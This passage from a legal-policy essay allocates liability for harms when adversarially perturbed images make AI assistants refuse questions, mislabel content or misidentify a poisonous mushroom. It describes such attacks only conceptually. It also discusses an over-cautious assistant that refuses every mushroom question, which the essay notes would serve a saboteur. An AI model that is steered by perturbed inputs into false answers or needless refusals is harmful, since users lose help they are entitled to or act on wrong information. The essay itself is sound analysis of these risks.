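The law leaves users to bear many losses from perturbed images, especially refusals and purely financial losses. Experts have not settled whether users should bear them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it uncertain whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users all affect what a system does. Companies also don't publish everything about how they manage risks, so it is hard to trace a harm to one design choice. Perturbed images involve another party, the person who posts them, who belongs to none of these groups and may never have used the model.

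### Who should pay, and why

The simplest answer is to hold the wrongdoer responsible. Someone who perturbs a photo to poison people intends the harm and uses everyone else to cause it. In a related proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would shield developers that join a private governance scheme from tort claims (civil claims for harm) when users misuse their models, but not from claims over a company's own use of its model.

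That proposal addresses users who misuse the model, but here the user is the victim. Shielding the provider from liability would leave her with a claim only against the poster, whom she may never find. Holding the poster responsible also doesn't absolve everyone else. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal analysis of copyright and generative AI, gives the example of a credit-card processor that loses customer data to a hacker. The processor can't escape responsibility by calling the hack "adversarial" usage, because people expect it to anticipate attackers.

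Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, asked a different question in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970): who could have avoided the accident most cheaply? If that party bears the loss, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm. An American judge, Learned Hand, had put a similar idea into a formula for carelessness in 1947. A party is careless if it omits a precaution for which

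$$B < P \cdot L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident that it would prevent, and $L$ the size of the loss.

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), an early work of security economics, compares disputes over cash-machine withdrawals in America and Britain. American banks had to prove that the customer was wrong, while British customers had to prove that the bank was wrong. American banks spent less on security and suffered less fraud because, Anderson argues, they had a reason to spend the money well.

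Calabresi's rule could, awkwardly, make the user responsible in the mushroom case, since the cheapest precaution is not to eat the mushroom. Courts also rarely know what precautions cost. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested that a court could instead ask who was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. For perturbed images, that is usually the provider, which can test its own model. Most users can't make this comparison because they don't know the risk exists.

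Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, apply a similar idea to adversarial inputs, though they divide engineering jobs and not legal liability. They assign altered inputs to the system's software developers, who can process an image before the model receives it, network attacks to security staff, and the model's structure to data scientists. They want everyone concerned to share the defence. Their scheme leaves out the platform that carries the image, and sharing makes it easy for each party to wait for the others. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) notes that Helen Nissenbaum identified this problem of "many hands" as a barrier to accountability in computing in 1996.

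A third view is that whoever profits from a risk should bear the loss. Justice Roger Traynor argued in *Escola* (1944), a California case about an exploding bottle, that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over its customers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, think his reasoning extends to most companies that train and deploy AI. Liu, Hadfield-Menell and Lipton (2021), in *When Curation Becomes Creation*, complain that social platforms, by contrast, arrange posts however they like and benefit from doing so, but escape almost all liability for the content.

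But users benefit too, often without paying, and a provider that had to pay for every injury might withdraw a service that blind people use to read labels. Traynor's defenders can answer that if a service survives only by leaving injuries uncompensated, the injured are subsidising everyone else. Insurance is a harder problem because it works best when accidents happen independently, but one successful image can mislead many people at once.

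A fourth view holds a party responsible for what it knew or vouched for. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that people expect less from a free chatbot than from a specialised paid service or one that a bank offers. On this view, a company that presents its assistant as a reliable fact-checker should answer for false fact-checks. The better test of knowledge is what a careful company would have found out. If the test were actual knowledge, a company could object that none of its employees knew about the image or the answer, and companies would benefit from knowing little. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the same danger for AI agents. If liability depended mainly on culpability, companies could blame the agent's autonomy, and an operator could avoid liability by failing to control the agent.

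Users also owe reasonable care. If they can't see the perturbation, how much care is reasonable depends on what they could have checked and what was at stake.

### Whether the lack of a reliable defence excuses the provider

A provider can argue that it was not careless, because nobody knows how to stop these attacks. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) considered this argument for a consumer drone that causes damage after an adversarial example defeats its state-of-the-art image recognition. They could not say whether the drone's maker was negligent, because the industry had no standard practice to judge its conduct against. The maker might also have taken the model from academics, converted it to other software and run it on a commercial cloud, which would make it hard to establish which part failed.

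English law gives professionals a related defence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that, under the *Bolam* case, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. But the practice must stand up to "logical scrutiny", so a provider could not defend doing nothing merely by showing that other providers also do nothing.

The same work considers a developer who argues that a jailbreaking user broke the chain of causation. The developer would have to prove who the user was and that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that its own safeguards were sufficient. A provider that blames the person who posted an image would probably have to prove similar things, including that someone had perturbed the image, which is difficult without the original.

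The excuse is partly right. A company isn't careless for failing to install a defence that doesn't exist, or one that would spoil far more answers than it saved. However, the claim that errors are unavoidable is another of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability, and here it applies only to the misreading. The provider still chooses how confidently the assistant presents its answers and where to offer it. An assistant can name the most likely species and list features to compare, even when the user wants a one-word answer. A company can also require an agent to get approval before it buys anything.

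Such measures can be worthwhile even if attacks are very rare. Suppose a fuller answer to a question about wild food costs one cent in computing and the user's time, and a serious poisoning costs $1 million. By Hand's formula, the fuller answer is worth its cost if it prevents more than one poisoning per 100 million questions. These figures are invented, and people ignore many warnings. Unlike cleaning every image, though, giving a fuller answer to these questions doesn't make other answers less accurate.

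A provider can be too cautious. If it makes its assistant refuse every question about mushrooms, the assistant becomes useless on that subject, which is what a saboteur would want. Zhang and colleagues propose a more moderate approach in which the authority people give AI systems should match "their actual robustness, not their apparent sophistication". They also suggest that models should spell out their reasoning, which can expose a misreading.

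A provider that took every sensible precaution was not careless, but Traynor's argument about spreading losses also applies to unavoidable injuries.

### Whether users should have known better

Trusting a stranger's picture is a weak reason to blame the user, because providers invite people to upload pictures and ask about them, and an assistant built into a social media platform exists largely to answer questions about other people's posts. Advice to use only images from trusted sources would rule out fact-checking, since people check a photo because they don't trust it.

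*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) criticises developers for using their policies to shift responsibility to users, who are often the wrong people to bear it. According to the paper, such policies are likely to influence companies, which try to avoid legal risk, but not the average individual. A clause that made users responsible for hidden perturbations would be an extreme case, because even users who read it could do little to comply.

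People may still blame the user more than they should. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans act as jurors in invented accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice or the loss of business data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

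One participant had assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the shares became 25%, 30% and 45%. The company's share fell even though the AI was its own product. The researchers call this "blame leakage". In 73% of the 97 cases in which participants had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. This is partly because the remaining shares must still add up to 100%. When the researchers allowed for proportional growth, they still found leakage in 27% of cases.

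None of the scenarios involved a perturbed image, so the percentages may not apply to cases that do. But in the mushroom case the user is also the victim, so blame shifted to either would fall on the same person. A company that describes its assistant as an independent adviser could benefit from this.

Users still have a duty to take reasonable care, which depends on the risk of acting on a wrong answer. They can accept an assistant's answer about the style of a painting, but before eating a wild mushroom they should ask an expert, because a photo is a poor basis for that decision even if it hasn't been perturbed. This duty doesn't require users to detect an attack.

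### A harmless question refused

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant which city a photo shows, and the assistant refuses because a rival of its provider has perturbed the photo. The rival knows what it did and gains if the traveller switches to its assistant. The platform has only an ordinary-looking file and earns a little from another post. The provider controls the refusal message and could notice that many people are getting refusals about the same picture. The provider gains nothing from the refusal and may lose a customer. The traveller loses a few minutes and can try another assistant.

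The provider should give users an explanation rather than compensate them for a few lost minutes, because the payments would cost more to administer than they were worth. It should say whether the question broke its rules or its model failed to process the image, and suggest trying another copy of the image. It often won't know which happened, but it can say so instead of implying that the user did something wrong.

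If 10,000 users lose three minutes each, they lose 500 hours in total, and the provider loses some of their goodwill. The provider is the right party to pursue the rival, because it has the refused requests and a reason to pay for an investigation. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend designing systems to support such investigations, with suitable logs, alerts during an attack and a response plan. Those logs would contain users' private pictures, so the provider should limit what it keeps and for how long.

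### An account suspended over a false label

No known account suspension has resulted from a perturbed image, but suppose a designer uploads a perturbed photo of a parked van to an online image editor. The editor's guard model labels the photo as sexual content, and the service automatically suspends her account, so she loses access to her clients' files.

The poster wanted to disrupt the service and may not care who suffers. The designer knew only that the photo showed a van, and the site where she found it had no reason to object to it. The service knew that its guard could be wrong, saved money by not having a person check, and alone chose the penalty. The service could blame the guard's developer, who could blame the poster, but that wouldn't restore the designer's account.

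The service should bear most of the responsibility towards her, because looking at the photo takes seconds. Its responsibility also grows with time. Before she complains, the service has only the guard's label. Once an employee has opened the image, the service knows that the label is false and is responsible for any further delay.

The first remedy is therefore an appeal to a person who looks at the picture. If the label is wrong, the service should restore the account, delete the accusation from its records and correct any report it has sent to others. Compensation for lost work makes sense, at least once the service has had a fair chance to check. Quick reinstatement could let real offenders back in, so the service can pause uploads during the review, which does less harm than closing the account. Reviewers will have to look at disturbing material, but that burden doesn't justify leaving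 innocent users under accusations that nobody has checked.

### A poisonous mushroom approved in public

Suppose a user believes Grok's answer about the perturbed image of a death cap, eats the mushroom the poster recommended, and survives with liver damage.

The poster knew the species and chose the picture and the caption. The user could have asked an expert. The company that runs both the platform and the assistant probably didn't know about this image, but it could have known about the weakness, which Zhang and colleagues say they reported to xAI.

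If separate companies ran the platform and the model, the platform could say that it didn't write the answer, and the model provider could say that it knew nothing about the poster. A company that runs both can't use either excuse. It has the original upload, the poster's account and the public answer, and it benefits from the traffic on both the post and the reply. It can also find and warn the other people who received the same answer, which an outside provider might be unable to do.

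A combined company may complain that such a rule punishes it for building both services, and it could respond by splitting them into separate companies on paper. The rule should therefore assign responsibility by what each service does, whoever owns it. Separate companies can agree by contract to exchange warnings and share costs. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar point about a model's developer and deployer, who can settle their shares between themselves, so the injured person shouldn't have to do it for them.

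*Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, is a loose precedent for adding up the fault from one company's different roles. The jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two, and the total of 64% passed the 60% threshold above which the employer could have to pay for other defendants too. The reason for counting a platform and its assistant together is similar, although they are not employer and employee.

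The harder problem is a poster whom nobody can trace. Even an identified account may prove little, since Zhang and colleagues note that a manipulated product image can look like a routine submission and leave the seller room to deny everything. Suppose the user's loss is $100,000 and a jury gives the poster 70% of the fault, the company 20% and the user 10%. If the poster never pays, the result depends on the rule for missing shares:

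| Rule | The company pays | The user bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only for its own share | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| The others divide the poster's share in proportion to their own | $66,667 | $33,333 |
| The company also covers the poster's share (joint and several liability) | $90,000 | $10,000 |

Under the first rule, the user bears four-fifths of the loss, despite having half as much fault as the company. The last rule looks harsh on the company, which pays nine-tenths of the loss for a fifth of the fault, but the company is better able than the user to find the poster and recover the money.

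Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability as a narrow exception for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A company whose assistant had named the species and told the user to consult an expert would therefore have a good argument against paying the poster's share of the damages. The researchers also found that people rarely changed their findings of fault once they knew such rules. The exception may therefore not distort verdicts much, though a survey is weak evidence of how a real jury would decide.

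Compensation helps only the person who was poisoned, so the company should also correct the answer in the thread and notify those who saw it, since some of them may be planning to eat the same thing.

### A journalist and a protected photo

Suppose a woman perturbs a photo of herself at a demonstration before posting it, and the perturbation causes an assistant to refuse a journalist's question about the photo. The woman gains some privacy. She knows about the perturbation but not who will ask about the photo, while the platform and the assistant's provider do not know that the photo was perturbed. The journalist loses some time but can still look at the photo, ask colleagues or contact the woman.

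Nobody has done wrong, because someone who posts a picture for people to look at hasn't promised that a model can analyse it. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that dissidents in a totalitarian state should be able to evade face detection with specially printed glasses, and ask researchers to remember such uses. The journalist should be told that the assistant couldn't process the image, but isn't owed compensation.

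People who protect their photos still have some duties towards those who ask in good faith:

- They should prefer a refusal to a false description where they can. A tool that makes the assistant describe something else could lead the journalist to print a mistake, perhaps about another person.
- They should not perturb pictures on which other people's safety depends, such as a medicine label or an evacuation map.
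- They should add a written description for blind readers if they can do so without giving away what they want to hide.

Requiring everyone who perturbs photos to announce it would go too far, because a stalker would then know which photos to clean. The case for disclosure is stronger when a government office perturbs official photos to hinder reporters, because the office has a duty to the public and little privacy to protect.

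This case also limits what the provider should do for the traveller. Cleaning the image and trying again after a refusal would help him, but it would also remove the woman's protection, because the provider can't tell the two photos apart. The provider could try again only when the question is about objects or printed text, and leave the refusal in place when someone asks who a person is or where they live. That would still answer some questions the woman wanted to block. It would also leave the traveller's question about the city unanswered, because the same question about the woman's photo could reveal her location.

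### Where the principles agree and conflict

The principles point to the following parties:

| Principle | Refused traveller | Suspended designer | Poisoned user | Refused journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrongdoer pays | The rival | The poster | The poster | Nobody |
| The cheapest avoider pays | The rival, then the provider | The service | The user or the company | The journalist |
| Whoever profits pays | The rival | The service | The company | Nobody clearly |
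| Whoever knew or vouched pays | The rival | The service | The poster and the company | Nobody |
| Users take reasonable care | No failing | No failing | Some failing | She should check elsewhere |

The principles conflict least over the suspension. The person who posted the image started it, but every reason for holding someone else responsible applies to the service that imposed the penalty. In the journalist's case, the principles mostly imply that she should bear a small loss.

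The conflict is sharpest in the mushroom case, because the user could easily have avoided the injury, while the company profited from the assistant and vouched for its answer. The rule for the victim's own fault therefore matters a great deal. Under contributory negligence, an old doctrine that Nguyen and colleagues describe, any fault by the victim bars all compensation, so the user would lose the whole $100,000 for her 10% share of the fault. Comparative negligence would deduct only $10,000. That gives users a reason to be careful and keeps a company liable when it encouraged them to ask.
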